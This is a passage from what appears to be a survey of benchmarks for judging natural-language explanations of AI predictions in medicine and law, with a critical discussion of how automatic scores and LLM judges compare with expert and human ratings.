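Havaldar and colleagues use the maximum of a claim's group scores so that a loose connection to a second criterion doesn't lower the claim's score. Averaging the two group scores would give the heart-rate claim 0.75. They prove that the maximum is the only rule that meets four conditions, including that a claim with one full match gets full credit and that weaker matches never reduce it. The proof justifies using the maximum only to someone who accepts those conditions.

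T-FIX lacks a useful property of FIX, which gives a lower score to explanations that ignore part of the input. FIX does this by dividing by the number of features in the input. T-FIX divides by the number of claims in the explanation, so leaving out evidence does not in itself lower the score. If our explanation had stopped after the heart rate, its score would have been 1 instead of 0.5, even though it would have left out lactate. To detect omissions, a benchmark needs a second measure, such as the share of the warning signs in the patient's record that the explanation mentions.

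Havaldar and colleagues examine the range of criteria that explanations use across a whole dataset. Explanations for higher-scoring tasks, such as judging politeness, tended to draw more evenly on the full list of criteria. This dataset-wide analysis can't show whether any one explanation left out something important.

### Scores on seven tasks

In January 2026, Havaldar and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, GPT-5-mini, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 100 examples from each of seven tasks. Each model explained its answers in response to a plain prompt and to three others that told it, respectively, to reason step by step, question itself, and break the problem into smaller questions. The table shows the average over the six models with the plain prompt, and the range over all 24 combinations of model and prompt.

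| Task | Input | Average, plain prompt | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion of a Reddit comment | Text | 0.89 | 0.66–0.92 |
| Politeness of a message | Text | 0.87 | 0.64–0.90 |
| Properties of the universe from a map of matter | Image | 0.82 | 0.63–0.91 |
| Type of astronomical object | Plot of brightness over time | 0.76 | 0.54–0.89 |
| Safe areas to cut in gallbladder surgery | Image | 0.68 | 0.51–0.77 |
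| Risk of cardiac arrest | Plot of heart activity, with patient details | 0.49 | 0.22–0.68 |
| Risk of sepsis | Timed measurements and medications | 0.44 | 0.30–0.56 |

Only the first two tasks take ordinary text as input. The model also receives the sepsis records as text, but in the form of lists of times, measurements and values. T-FIX therefore provides much more evidence about natural-language explanations than about explanations of language tasks.

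The more elaborate prompts did not consistently help, and no model was best throughout. The two Gemini models had the highest scores on sepsis and the lowest on cardiac arrest.

Havaldar and colleagues suggest that medical tasks are harder because they require doctors to combine several signs. The criteria may also contribute to the difficulty. All nine sepsis criteria describe warning signs, but half of the patients in the sample were not at high risk. A good explanation for one of these patients would mention a normal heart rate and normal lactate. Under the grader's instructions, claims that contradict a criterion score 0, and in one printed example a raised platelet count scores 0 because the criterion concerns low counts. Sound explanations of "No" answers may therefore lose points. Reporting separate averages for the two groups of patients would show how much this affects the scores.

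#### Alignment and accuracy

A model can score high on alignment and still answer incorrectly. On cardiac arrest with the plain prompt, Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest alignment, at 0.68, but only 45% of its answers were correct. Claude Haiku 4.5 had an alignment of 0.53 and was correct 68% of the time. On the emotion task, where alignment was highest, the models chose the correct label out of 28 between 27% and 41% of the time.

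Havaldar and colleagues also calculated the correlation between alignment and accuracy for each task and prompt. Most correlations were small or not statistically significant. With 100 examples, they had an 86% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.30 but only a 52% chance of detecting one of 0.20, so a weak link remains possible. Errors by the grader would make such a link even harder to detect.

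Expert alignment does not show that an explanation is faithful either. LIBERTy's disease task tests which symptoms influenced a model's output, but T-FIX tests only whether experts would accept the stated reasons. In the example of the 37-year-old, the first explanation might be the more faithful one. If developers trained that model to score higher on T-FIX, age and distress might disappear from its explanations but still influence its output, and doctors would no longer be warned of that influence.

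### Checking the pipeline

To check the language model's work, Havaldar and colleagues had two annotators review each of 35 explanations, five per task. The annotators were PhD students in machine learning who co-wrote the paper, and the experts had taught them how to evaluate the explanations. They scored the output of each stage 1 if it was correct, 0.5 if partly correct and 0 if wrong.

| Stage | Average accuracy | Cohen's kappa |
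|---|---|---|
| Splitting into claims | 0.94 | 0.72 |
| Filtering and grouping | 0.87 | 0.40 |
| Scoring the groups | 0.92 | 0.41 |

The accuracy is encouraging, but agreement between annotators on the second and third stages is only moderate, and for sepsis the overall kappa was 0.35. The annotators were also reviewing the model's existing output, which makes it easy to accept a borderline decision. A stricter test would have doctors group and score the claims themselves without seeing the model's version.

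The experts reviewed 10 to 20 explanations for each task in interviews and agreed with most of the scores. The sepsis specialists, however, thought that the grader still sometimes separately scored signs that belonged together. They also noted that some explanations treated risk factors as diagnostic criteria, and that real diagnosis is more flexible than a set of scoring rules. The astronomers objected to giving full credit for the claim that fading at all wavelengths pointed to a particular type of supernova, because many short-lived events fade this way. Only ten experts covered the seven tasks, so other specialists could well raise different objections.

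The main grader, GPT-5-mini, was also one of the models being graded. Havaldar and colleagues repeated the scoring with two other graders on three tasks and concluded that the rankings were largely consistent. On the surgery task, however, GPT-5.2 came first with one of the other graders, second with the other and last with GPT-5-mini. GPT-5-mini ranked its own explanations first on that task, but one of the other graders also ranked them first, so this is not clear evidence that it favoured itself. A comparison between two models on T-FIX should still use more than one grader, because the ranking can change with the grader.

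### Using explanations that experts have already written

A benchmark can use experts' own explanations as its answer key instead of a list of criteria. *CGBENCH* (Queen, Zhang and Zou, 2025) contains 2,680 explanations from ClinGen, a resource funded by the US National Institutes of Health. ClinGen's curators read research papers to decide whether a gene or gene variant causes a disease. They record what kind of evidence a paper provides, how strong it is and why. For example, one code they use means that well-established laboratory studies show no damage to the protein's function.

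A language model receives a paper and must choose the right code and explain its choice. A second language model judges whether the explanation refers to the same evidence as the curator's and draws the same conclusion. Suppose a paper reports two experiments, one on how well a protein works and one on how much of it the cell produces. If the curator relied on the first and the model cites the second, the explanations don't match, even if the code is correct.

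Queen and colleagues made this comparison for one task, and only where the model had chosen the correct code. GPT-4o's explanations matched the curators' explanations 48.6% of the time. Adding 30 examples of codes with curators' explanations to its prompt raised this to 70.4%. The other two models each gained about 3 percentage points.

Queen and colleagues suggest that the examples may have taught the models to imitate the curators' style, which could make the judge more likely to report a match. The two percentages for GPT-4o also cover different sets of cases, because the examples helped it choose the right code more often. Their conclusion that models often hallucinate or misinterpret results even with the right code therefore seems too strong. As they acknowledge, the judge gives no credit for a valid alternative reading of a paper. It also makes mistakes, with an F1 of 0.744 against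 a small manual review.

This design depends on an archive that few fields have. ClinGen's curators follow detailed written guidelines and record their reasons as part of the job. Anyone building a similar benchmark for another field would have to find a similar archive or pay experts to create one. Unlike T-FIX, this design also can't be used to score an explanation of a new paper until an expert has written one for comparison.

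#### More than one reference explanation

Experts can word the same reason in different ways, so *MedExQA* (Kim, Wu and colleagues, 2024) provides two explanations of each correct answer. Its 965 multiple-choice questions come from mock tests and online exams in five specialties, including clinical psychology and speech-language pathology. The benchmark scores a model's explanation with BLEU, ROUGE, BERTScore and a similar measure called METEOR. If the model chooses the wrong answer, its explanation scores 0.

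Kim and colleagues report that scores based on multiple explanations agreed better with human ratings than scores based on one. The evidence is limited, because the ratings came from three people with master's degrees in health-related subjects, who assessed explanations for 25 questions. A second explanation helps with paraphrases, but a model that gives a different valid reason may still score badly. It also doesn't help detect fluent but incorrect explanations, which is why Wang, Mercer and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Medical Question Answering*, consider ratings by experts essential.

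MedExQA gives wrong answers a score of 0, so it measures accuracy and explanation quality together. One version of GPT-4 answered 78.8% of the questions correctly on average across the specialties, but only 30.8% in speech-language pathology. About 69% of its explanations in that specialty therefore scored 0, whatever they contained. A good explanation would also score 0 if the exam's answer key wrongly marked its answer as incorrect.

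The method could work for exams in other subjects, but it needs questions with one agreed answer. It would suit questions about drug interactions better than questions about whether a frail patient should have surgery, on which two doctors may reasonably disagree. The similarly named *MedExpQA* (2024) instead gives models doctors' explanations as background knowledge and measures how well the models then answer the questions.

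### Combining plausibility and faithfulness

Shailya, Rajpal and colleagues (2025), in *LExT*, propose a single trust score for medical explanations. If P is plausibility and F is faithfulness, each between 0 and 1, the score is their harmonic mean:

LExT = 2PF / (P + F)

The LExT score penalizes a large gap between plausibility and faithfulness. On Q-Pain, a set of cases about pain treatment, Google's Gemma model had a plausibility of 0.79 and a faithfulness of 0.23. The average of these is 0.51, but the LExT score was 0.36. On PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research, Gemma's LExT score was 0.69. Llama 3 scored higher than Gemma on Q-Pain (0.66) but lower on PubMedQA (0.53).

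The table shows the parts of the score and Gemma's results.

| Part | What it measures | Q-Pain | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Similarity to an expert's explanation | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Consistency | Stability when the question is repeated or reworded | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Question answering | Whether the explanation answers questions based on it | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Counterfactual stability | Whether the model changes its answer when given an explanation for the opposite one | 0.47 | 0.82 |
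| Contextual faithfulness | Whether the model says it lacks information when key words are missing | 0.00 | 0.47 |

Plausibility is the average of correctness and consistency. To measure correctness, Shailya and colleagues compare the vectors that a language model computes for the two explanations. Vectors alone can be badly misleading. A nonsensical output that mentioned software and an essay had a similarity of 0.88 to a doctor's explanation about broken ribs. They therefore multiply the similarity by a weight based on medical terms:

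weight = (share of the explanation's medical terms that are also in the reference)^0.2

The nonsensical output shared no medical terms with the reference, so its score fell to 0. But the small exponent makes the weight lenient. If only one in ten medical terms matches, the weight is still 0.63.

Consistency is one minus the variance of the similarity scores. These scores rarely vary much, so every model scored at least 0.96 for consistency on both datasets. Half of the plausibility score is therefore almost the same for every model, including those that are consistently wrong. Meditron, a model trained on medical texts, scored only 0.33 for correctness on Q-Pain but 0.66 for plausibility.

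The other three parts are supposed to make up the faithfulness score. In 11 of the 12 published results, however, that score equals the average of the last two parts, so the question-answering test appears to have had no effect. Including the test would lower Llama 3's faithfulness score on Q-Pain from 0.66 to 0.57.

The two tests that did count also have problems. Counterfactual stability, like FaithLM's contradictory hints, can reward a model for being easily swayed, and a medical model that resists a false explanation loses points. Contextual faithfulness rewards a model for answering "Unknown" when words are missing. Meditron scored 0.59 on this test for Q-Pain, which Shailya and colleagues attribute to its tendency to answer "Unknown" by default. The main experiments do not compare LExT scores with doctors' ratings, so it is unclear whether doctors would have more trust in higher-scoring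 explanations.

Measuring correctness with LExT requires reference explanations from experts and a program that recognizes the field's technical terms. Shailya and colleagues describe LExT as suitable for any field, including law and finance, but their program recognizes 41 types of medical term, so a legal version would need a different program and new references. The two faithfulness tests need neither, but using them for legal questions would present the same difficulty with models that are easily swayed or often answer "Unknown".

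## Explanations of legal judgments

Courts usually publish reasons for their decisions, but these are an imperfect reference for evaluating a model's explanation. They justify the court's decision, and a model may have predicted the same decision on other grounds. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From "Thinking" to "Justifying"*, point out that legal theory separates how someone arrives at an answer from how they defend it. A judgment is a defence, so it may not fully describe even how the judge reached the decision.

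Judgments are long, and lawyers may disagree about which passages matter. In a case about police violence, one lawyer might mark only the paragraph that describes the beating, while another might also mark the paragraphs about the prosecutor's failure to investigate.

### The datasets that set the pattern

*Paragraph-level Rationale Extraction through Regularization* (Chalkidis, Fergadiotis and colleagues, March 2021) released a dataset of 11,000 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. A model reads the facts of a case and predicts which articles of the European Convention on Human Rights the applicant accused the state of violating. This is easier than predicting the Court's decision, which depends heavily on earlier cases. The model also selects the paragraphs that support its prediction. Test cases have 25 paragraphs on average and at most 259.

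The dataset has two answer keys. The first comes from the judges, who often refer back to the facts by number, as in "See paragraphs 2 and 4", so a program could collect these references for every case. The second covers 50 test cases, for which a lawyer with experience of the Court marked the paragraphs that supported the allegations. Only one lawyer did this, so agreement between annotators cannot be measured.

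Chalkidis and colleagues compared the selections using R-precision. If the lawyer marked nine paragraphs, this is the share of the model's nine most confident selections that the lawyer also marked. The best model scored 53.6%, compared with 35.1% for random selection. With nine marked paragraphs, that is roughly five matches instead of three. Certain kinds of language easily misled the models, such as mentions of medical examinations, which they treated as support for allegations of torture even without concrete evidence. But the lawyer noted that some of the marked paragraphs could be enough to justify an allegation, so a low-scoring selection may still be adequate.

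The automatic key omitted some paragraphs that the lawyer had marked and included others that the judges had mentioned for technical reasons. The five models still ranked in the same order on R-precision under both keys, apart from a tie. This agreement is encouraging for researchers who cannot pay lawyers, but most gaps between models were smaller than the variation between training runs.

Two months later, *ILDC for CJPE* (Malik, Sanjay and colleagues, 2021) introduced a corpus of about 35,000 cases from the Supreme Court of India. The task is to predict whether the court accepted an appeal and to explain the prediction. In 56 cases, legal experts marked the sentences that explained the decision. Malik and colleagues found that their algorithm's explanations differed significantly from the experts'. The corpus is still the standard benchmark for Indian legal text, according to *Falkor-IRAC*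 (2026). *Legal Judgment Reimagined* (2024) introduced a newer dataset, PredEx, whose test set alone has expert explanations for 3,044 appeals.

*From Dissonance to Insights* (2023) collected lawyers' word-level annotations of cases under the European Convention on Human Rights, separately for each article, and investigated why the lawyers disagreed.

The labels can be wrong too. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, checked the 2019 European dataset on which Chalkidis and colleagues built their 2021 dataset. Only 1,143 of the 5,263 cases labeled as non-violations were labeled correctly. Most of the others were inadmissible, so the Court had never decided whether there was a violation. If a case was inadmissible because the applicant missed a deadline, no passage about the applicant's treatment could explain the outcome. The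 2021 dataset was much more accurate, with 1,005 of 1,045 labels correct.

### Ratings by practising advocates

Nair and Anish (2026), in *Vichara*, had four language models predict the outcomes of Indian appeals and explain them in five parts: facts, legal issues, applicable law, reasoning and conclusion. Three practising advocates, each with seven or eight years' experience, rated 25 explanations per model from 1 to 5 on three criteria:

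- Clarity is how readable and well organised the explanation is.
- Linking is how well it connects the facts to the predicted outcome.
- Usefulness is how much it would help a lawyer understand the reasoning.

Agreement was substantial, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) of 0.66 for clarity, 0.70 for linking and 0.63 for usefulness. The table compares the ratings with automatic scores on PredEx, which measure similarity to experts' explanations on a scale from 0 to 100.

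| Model | Clarity | Linking | Usefulness | ROUGE-1 | BLEU | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 4.57 | 4.96 | 4.37 | 38.60 | 3.24 | 82.79 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.11 | 4.44 | 3.85 | 35.75 | 2.74 | 82.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.44 | 3.29 | 3.33 | 38.70 | 7.06 | 81.66 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.43 | 3.77 | 3.29 | 32.14 | 3.06 | 81.55 |

Qwen had the highest ROUGE-1 and BLEU scores, but the advocates clearly preferred GPT-4o mini and ranked Qwen last on linking. Nair and Anish had expected these word-overlap measures to be unreliable because the experts' explanations do not follow the five-part format. BERTScore did better, ranking the advocates' two favourites highest both here and on the 56 expert-marked cases from Malik and colleagues' corpus. However, its scores for the four models differed by less than 1.5 points, and four models are too few to establish that it works.

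The ratings did not follow accuracy either. Llama predicted 76.9% of the PredEx outcomes correctly and Mistral 69.4%, but the advocates rated Mistral's explanations higher on all three criteria.

The high ratings do not show that these systems can explain a forecast made from the facts before a judgment exists. Vichara searches the case document for rulings by the court deciding the appeal, summarises them and compares the summary with what the appellant wanted. Its explanations therefore partly restate the court's own reasons. They could be very useful to a lawyer with a long judgment to read.

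### Overlap scores, a language-model grader and experts

*NyayaRAG* (Nigam, Patnaik and colleagues, 2025) tested how the information given to one model, Llama-3.1-8B, affected its explanations of Indian judgments. Some inputs contained a summary of the whole case and others only the facts, with or without statutes and precedents. Legal experts rated a sample of the explanations from 1 to 10 for factual accuracy, legal relevance and completeness. GPT-4o mini graded explanations on the same scale using G-Eval, a method for assessing text with a language model. The table gives the results for cases with a single outcome.

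| Input | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | G-Eval | Experts | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case summary | 0.16 | 0.52 | 4.17 | 5.2 | 0.42 |
| Summary and statutes | 0.17 | 0.53 | 4.21 | 5.5 | 0.51 |
| Summary and cited precedents | 0.16 | 0.51 | 3.45 | 4.6 | 0.37 |
| Summary and similar cases | 0.16 | 0.52 | 3.72 | 4.9 | 0.41 |
| Summary, statutes and precedents | 0.16 | 0.52 | 4.11 | 5.4 | 0.49 |
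| Facts only | 0.16 | 0.52 | 3.53 | 4.5 | 0.34 |
| Facts, statutes and precedents | 0.16 | 0.51 | 2.97 | 3.9 | 0.29 |

The overlap scores were almost constant, although the expert ratings ranged from 3.9 to 5.5. G-Eval's average grades were about 1.1 points lower than the experts' ratings but followed them much more closely than the overlap scores did, with a correlation of 0.98 across the seven inputs. This correlation compares averages, so G-Eval could still be wrong about many individual explanations. The experts agreed least about the explanations they rated worst.

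Nigam and colleagues conclude that facts alone are not enough for a persuasive legal explanation. Their comparison of facts with case summaries may exaggerate the difference, because the summaries include the court's reasoning and the prompt for writing them asks for the ruling. A model given a summary can paraphrase the judge instead of constructing its own argument, as it must when given only the facts. Even with the best input, the explanations scored only 5.5 out of 10.

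According to *Falkor-IRAC*, Indian systems also fail to check whether their reasoning can be traced to real precedents. An explanation that cites an invented case could still share many words with the reference.

### Are explanations of legal classifiers faithful?

Namazov and colleagues combined tests of faithfulness with lawyers' judgements. They trained a classifier to predict whether the European Court had found any violation, and used two methods to extract the passages behind its predictions. One lawyer marked passages in ten cases. This lawyer read only the facts, but knew which article was at issue and that the Court had found a violation. A second lawyer then judged whether the passages from the first lawyer and from each method supported a violation and were sufficient to infer one.

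The extracted passages scored well on faithfulness, measured by normalized versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, but differed substantially from the lawyers' reasons. The extraction methods may still have worked, since the classifier may have relied on legally irrelevant passages. The sample is small, and one person made the final assessment. It was also difficult to decide what counts as "supporting" a conclusion, and four legal experts worked through twelve pilot decisions to settle the guidelines.

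#### Does reducing bias change faithfulness?

El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (October 2026) asked in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* whether training a classifier to be less biased also changes how faithful its explanations are. They used the European cases and LegalBERT, a version of BERT trained on legal text. Their training method targets two dimensions of stereotypes, warmth and competence, by pushing the model's representations of opposite words further apart. They trained each version five times.

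| Measure | Ordinary training | Bias-reduction training |
|---|---|---|
| F1 (higher is better) | 0.670 | 0.656 |
| Gap in predictions by gender | 0.149 | 0.156 |
| Gap in predictions by ethnicity | 0.119 | 0.117 |
| Sufficiency, top 1% of tokens (lower is better) | 0.129 | 0.160 |
| Sufficiency, top 10% of tokens (lower is better) | 0.128 | 0.180 |

The training did not reduce bias, and sufficiency got worse in all five runs. Comprehensiveness barely changed. Pairing the same words at random instead of by opposite meaning had much the same effects, so the decline in sufficiency did not come from the theory of stereotypes. El Kacemi and colleagues conclude that auditors can't infer changes in fairness from changes in explanations. However, because the training did not reduce bias, the study can't show how reducing bias would affect faithfulness.

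The sufficiency scores are also odd. Keeping ten times as many tokens should preserve more of the model's confidence, but it made almost no difference after ordinary training and gave a worse score after bias-reduction training. The test replaces at least 90% of the text with mask tokens, so bias-reduction training may mainly have changed how the model reacts to masks. El Kacemi and colleagues leave open whether the model's reasoning changed and suggest tests that don't use masks.

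About 80% of the cases also exceed LegalBERT's limit of 512 tokens, so the model receives only their first and last 256 tokens. If the decisive fact is in the middle, no faithful explanation of this model can mention it. A benchmark that compared the model's highlights with the passages a lawyer marked in the full case would penalize the explanation method for omitting text that the model never received.

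#### Changing the law and keeping the facts

When a language model cites a legal article as the basis for its verdict, the verdict should depend on that article. *Cited but Not Consulted* (Sadhu, Arora and Seth, 2026) tests this by keeping the facts of a case fixed and changing the legal authority. In one example, prison staff read a detainee's medical letters without consent. The model first decides whether this violates Article 8, on private life, and then whether it violates Article 3, on torture.

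The study covers seven models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. When told to name the governing authority, the models named the right one in 66.7% to 100% of answers. Changing the authority changed the verdict in 30.0% to 76.7% of cases on two sets of court decisions, one European and one from the US Supreme Court. On one pair of European articles, rewording the question alone changed 13.8% to 23.3% of verdicts, so part of the effect may be ordinary instability in the models' answers.

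An unchanged verdict can be correct, because the same facts can violate both articles or neither. Sadhu and colleagues therefore consider the test cleaner when the correct verdicts for the two articles differ. Their lowest figures, 0% to 21.7%, come from a task in which the model picks the legal rule that a US precedent established. For this task, they replaced the precedent's name with "Doe v. Roe" but kept the surrounding text. A competent lawyer could often pick the same rule from that text, so these figures are weak evidence that the explanations were unfaithful.

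### Professional writing standards as a measure

Qian and colleagues developed six automatic scores for explanations in law, medicine and finance, based on conventions for presenting an argument. One of these conventions is CREAC, a common template taught to lawyers, which gives the conclusion, the rule, an explanation of the rule and the analysis, then repeats the conclusion. Another is "bottom line up front", a similar US military convention that many businesses have adopted.

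| Score | Full marks if the explanation |
|---|---|
| Answer first and last | Has the answer in its first and last 200 characters |
| Answer clarity | Includes a phrase such as "My answer is: Yes" |
| Separate conclusion | Has a heading such as "Conclusion:" |
| Terminology | Uses at least five terms from a list for the field |
| Links to evidence | Has at least three phrases such as "based on", and a sign of analysis |
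| Specific facts | Has at least four signs of detail, such as numbers or quotations, and at most one hedge |

All six scores correlated with whether the answer was correct, with coefficients from 0.20 to 0.42. Telling models to follow the format raised their average accuracy to 83.9%, from 78.6% with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting. But on the Hearsay task, which applies a US rule about evidence, accuracy was 54.5%, little better than guessing.

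The correlation may come partly from how easily a program can find the answer. Without the instructions about presentation, accuracy on yes-or-no questions about financial news fell to 35.1%, well below what guessing would achieve. This could happen if many answers were unclear and counted as wrong.

Qian and colleagues call the last three scores measures of faithfulness, but these scores only count words and phrases in the explanation. A false explanation with the right headings, terms and quotations would get full marks, and a careful lawyer's explanation would lose marks for using "generally" and "possibly". As Qian and colleagues acknowledge, the scores measure structure and not whether the justification is sound, and good structure can make a wrong answer more convincing. The scores are better suited to checking an explanation's format before a lawyer reads its content.

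### What carries over between legal systems

Lawyers elsewhere could probably use the advocates' three criteria with few changes, but the answer keys are much harder to transfer. The automatic key for European cases relies on the Court numbering the facts and referring back to them, so it would not work for courts that don't do this.

The outcomes also differ. The European Court rules on each article separately, while Vichara and NyayaRAG count an appeal as successful even if the court granted only part of it. A good explanation of a partly successful appeal has to give the reasons one claim succeeded and another failed, which a single label can't represent. The role of the facts can also vary within one court. The lawyer who worked with Chalkidis and colleagues considered decisions on torture more dependent on the facts than decisions on freedom of expression, so highlighted facts would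 explain less of a freedom of expression decision.

*Pre-trained Language Models for the Legal Domain* (2022) reports that two existing legal models predicted Indian judgments more accurately after further training on Indian legal text. This result does not measure the faithfulness of explanations.

Nair and Anish expect adapting Vichara to another country's procedures, doctrines and language to take substantial work. Even within India, their results cover only English-language appeals in the Supreme Court and high courts. In March 2025, about 45.5 million of India's more than 51 million pending cases were in district and subordinate courts.

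## Checking benchmark scores against human judgement

An automatic score is only useful if it tracks something that people want from an explanation, such as clarity or help with a decision. Researchers check this by collecting human judgements of the same explanations and comparing them with the scores. The conclusions they can draw depend on what they asked people to do.

### Ratings, preferences and performance

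In most studies, people rate each explanation on a scale. The advocates who assessed Vichara rated its explanations for clarity, linking and usefulness. Ratings are cheap to collect and can cover several qualities at once, but people use scales differently, so two raters with the same opinion of an explanation may give it a 3 and a 4.

Asking people to choose between two explanations of the same output avoids this problem. The result shows which explanation is better, but both could still be bad. Small leads are also hard to distinguish from ties. If 60 of 100 people prefer one explanation, the 95% interval for the true share runs from 50% to 69%.

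In the third kind of study, people do a task with and without explanations, and researchers score their decisions.

| What people do | Example for the film-review classifier | Claim the result can support |
|---|---|---|
| Rate an explanation | Score "The writer admired the acting" for clarity | People find it clear or convincing |
| Choose between two explanations | Pick the better of two sentences about one review | People prefer one method to another |
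| Do a task with an explanation's help | Accept or reverse the classifier's label | The explanation improves decisions |

### Why approval can't certify faithfulness

None of these results shows that an explanation is faithful, because people can't see how the model reached its output. If the classifier relied on "7 / 10" and ignored the prose, people would still give good ratings to the explanation "The writer admired the acting". The near-zero correlation between ICE's win rates and human marks is therefore no reason to reject ICE as a test of faithfulness.

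People can still help test faithfulness in simulatability studies, where they try to predict a model's outputs. Their predictions are scored against the model's actual outputs, so their opinion of the explanation doesn't affect the score.

LLM judges also cannot see how a model reached its prediction. *XAI-Arena* (Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.4 to rate explanations of predictions from tables of data, such as whether a customer would cancel a phone contract. GPT-5.4 scored each explanation from 1 to 7 on eight criteria, including how closely the explanation reflected the model's real reasoning. But it received only a description of the task, the prediction, some of the input values and the explanation, and it could not run the model.

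GPT-5.4 received the names of the explanation method and the type of model. For faithfulness, it rated SHAP's explanations 2.23 points higher on average than LIME's, and explanations of logistic regression 0.81 points higher than explanations of neural networks. These ratings may partly reflect what GPT-5.4 had learned about the methods' reputations. They had almost no correlation (−0.127) with the results of a test that removes the top-ranked features and measures the change in the model's output.

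The faithfulness ratings correlated strongly with stability, the degree to which similar inputs get similar explanations. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues note that this correlation may partly reflect the difference between SHAP and LIME. Stability is also weak evidence of faithfulness, since a method that always named the same feature would be perfectly stable.

### When explanations raise trust but not accuracy

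People can trust an explanation that doesn't help them. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021), people judged the sentiment of reviews and answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. The system's recommendations improved their accuracy, but adding explanations did not improve it further. Explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct.

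Acceptance can rise without any gain in accuracy. In an invented example, a classifier labels 100 reviews, 80 of them correctly, and a person accepts or reverses each label.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels accepted | 70 of 80 | 76 of 80 |
| Wrong labels accepted | 8 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| All labels accepted | 78 | 90 |
| Correct final decisions | 82 | 82 |

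A questionnaire about trust would probably favour the explanations, even though the six extra mistakes cancel out the six extra correct labels that the person accepts. A study of trust should therefore count acceptance separately for correct and wrong outputs. XAI-Arena includes a criterion called trust calibration, but it only measures opinions about how well the explanation would help someone adjust their trust.

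Buçinca and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy tasks and subjective measures can be misleading in evaluating explainable AI systems*, found that people's opinions of a system did not predict how well they performed with it. Results from simplified tasks, such as guessing the system's output, did not predict performance on real decisions either. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments and found that explanations from the system made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together.

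Porbeck, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity*, ran a comparable experiment with language models in place of people. The models explained why a piece of software had failed a test, then tried to repair it with or without the explanation. DeepSeek-V3.2 repaired the software in 50.0% of attempts both without an explanation and with one based on two sources of information, such as the code and the error message.

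The success rate was 78.9% with the highest-scoring quarter of explanations and 36.0% with the lowest-scoring quarter, so a bad explanation may be worse than none. But the study covered only 12 bugs, and a bug that is easy to explain is probably also easy to fix. Some of the difference may therefore come from the bugs rather than the explanations.

### How overlap and similarity scores compare with ratings

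Early studies cast doubt on automatic scores for written explanations. In *A Study of Automatic Metrics for the Evaluation of Natural Language Explanations*, Clinciu, Eshghi and Hastie (2021) had people rate explanations of probability diagrams for clarity and informativeness. BERTScore and similar measures correlated better with the ratings than BLEU and ROUGE did. In *e-ViL*, Kayser, Camburu and colleagues (2021) compared automatic scores with human ratings for explanations about images. They found only weak correlations and made human evaluation a central part of their benchmark.

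*Can LLM Reasoning Be Trusted?* (Nagarkar, Bogachev and Sharoff, January 2026) includes LLM judges in its comparison with human grades. People graded the solutions that five models gave to 50 statistics problems. Correctness of the answer counted for 40% of the grade, the step-by-step explanation for 35% and the reasoning for 25%. Three of the models then graded the solutions with the same rubric and a correct solution for reference.

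The comparison uses Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The last column gives (1 + τ) / 2, which is the share ranked in the same order if there are no ties.

| Measure | τ with explanation grade | τ with weighted grade | Pairs in same order, weighted grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | −0.006 | 0.022 | 51% |
| Similarity of sentence vectors | 0.071 | 0.082 | 54% |
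| BLEU | 0.079 | 0.098 | 55% |
| DeepSeek as judge | 0.209 | 0.298 | 65% |
| Mistral as judge | 0.456 | 0.482 | 74% |
| LLaMA as judge | 0.521 | 0.536 | 77% |

BERTScore was barely better than chance at picking the better of two solutions. Yet its average error on the 0-to-5 scale was 1.07 points, not much worse than DeepSeek's 0.89. A small average error therefore doesn't show that a measure can distinguish good explanations from bad ones.

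All three judges did much better than the older measures, but even the best put about a quarter of the pairs in the wrong order. DeepSeek produced the best solutions but was the worst judge, so a benchmark designer can't choose a judge by how well it does the task. All the judges' τ values may be slightly too low because Nagarkar and colleagues broke ties at random.

The judges were also worst at recognising bad work. In one problem, a gambler with $50 plays a fair game until he reaches $200 or loses everything, and the probability that he reaches $200 is 0.25. One solution used the wrong method and gave 0.0519. DeepSeek had the correct solution for comparison, but still gave this one 3.5 out of 5 for correctness and called it mostly correct. A judge of explanations usually has no such reference.

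### Language models as judges

Four other studies from 2026 compared LLM judges with people. Their main results range from strong agreement to none, but much of the difference comes from how each study measured agreement.

#### When almost everything passes

To check their judges, Porbeck and colleagues asked 12 people with a background in software engineering to assess 24 explanations of software failures, three for each of eight bugs. The people and the judges marked each explanation pass or fail on four criteria. The table averages the results for three judges, and its last two columns are calculated from the published pass rates and agreement.

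| Criterion | People's pass rate | Judges' pass rate | Agreement | Expected by chance | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies the problem | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| Explains the cause clearly | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.00 |
| Suggests what to do | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.04 |
| Is brief | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.03 |

Corrected for chance, the judges' agreement with people was close to zero on all four criteria, although Porbeck and colleagues conclude that the judges are reliable on the first three and weaker on brevity. One judge, Grok, passed every explanation on the criterion of suggesting what to do. Its agreement with people was therefore 0.903, the share of explanations that people passed, and a program that passed everything without reading it would have scored the same.

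The study included hardly any bad explanations, so this doesn't prove that the judges can't recognise them. The published figures imply that each of the 24 explanations got a pass from at least half of the raters on each of the first three criteria, so the test could not have shown whether a judge would catch one that most people would fail.

Brevity was the only criterion that divided people. They did not agree unanimously on any explanation, and they rated brevity the hardest criterion to apply. The judges still passed about 90% of the explanations.

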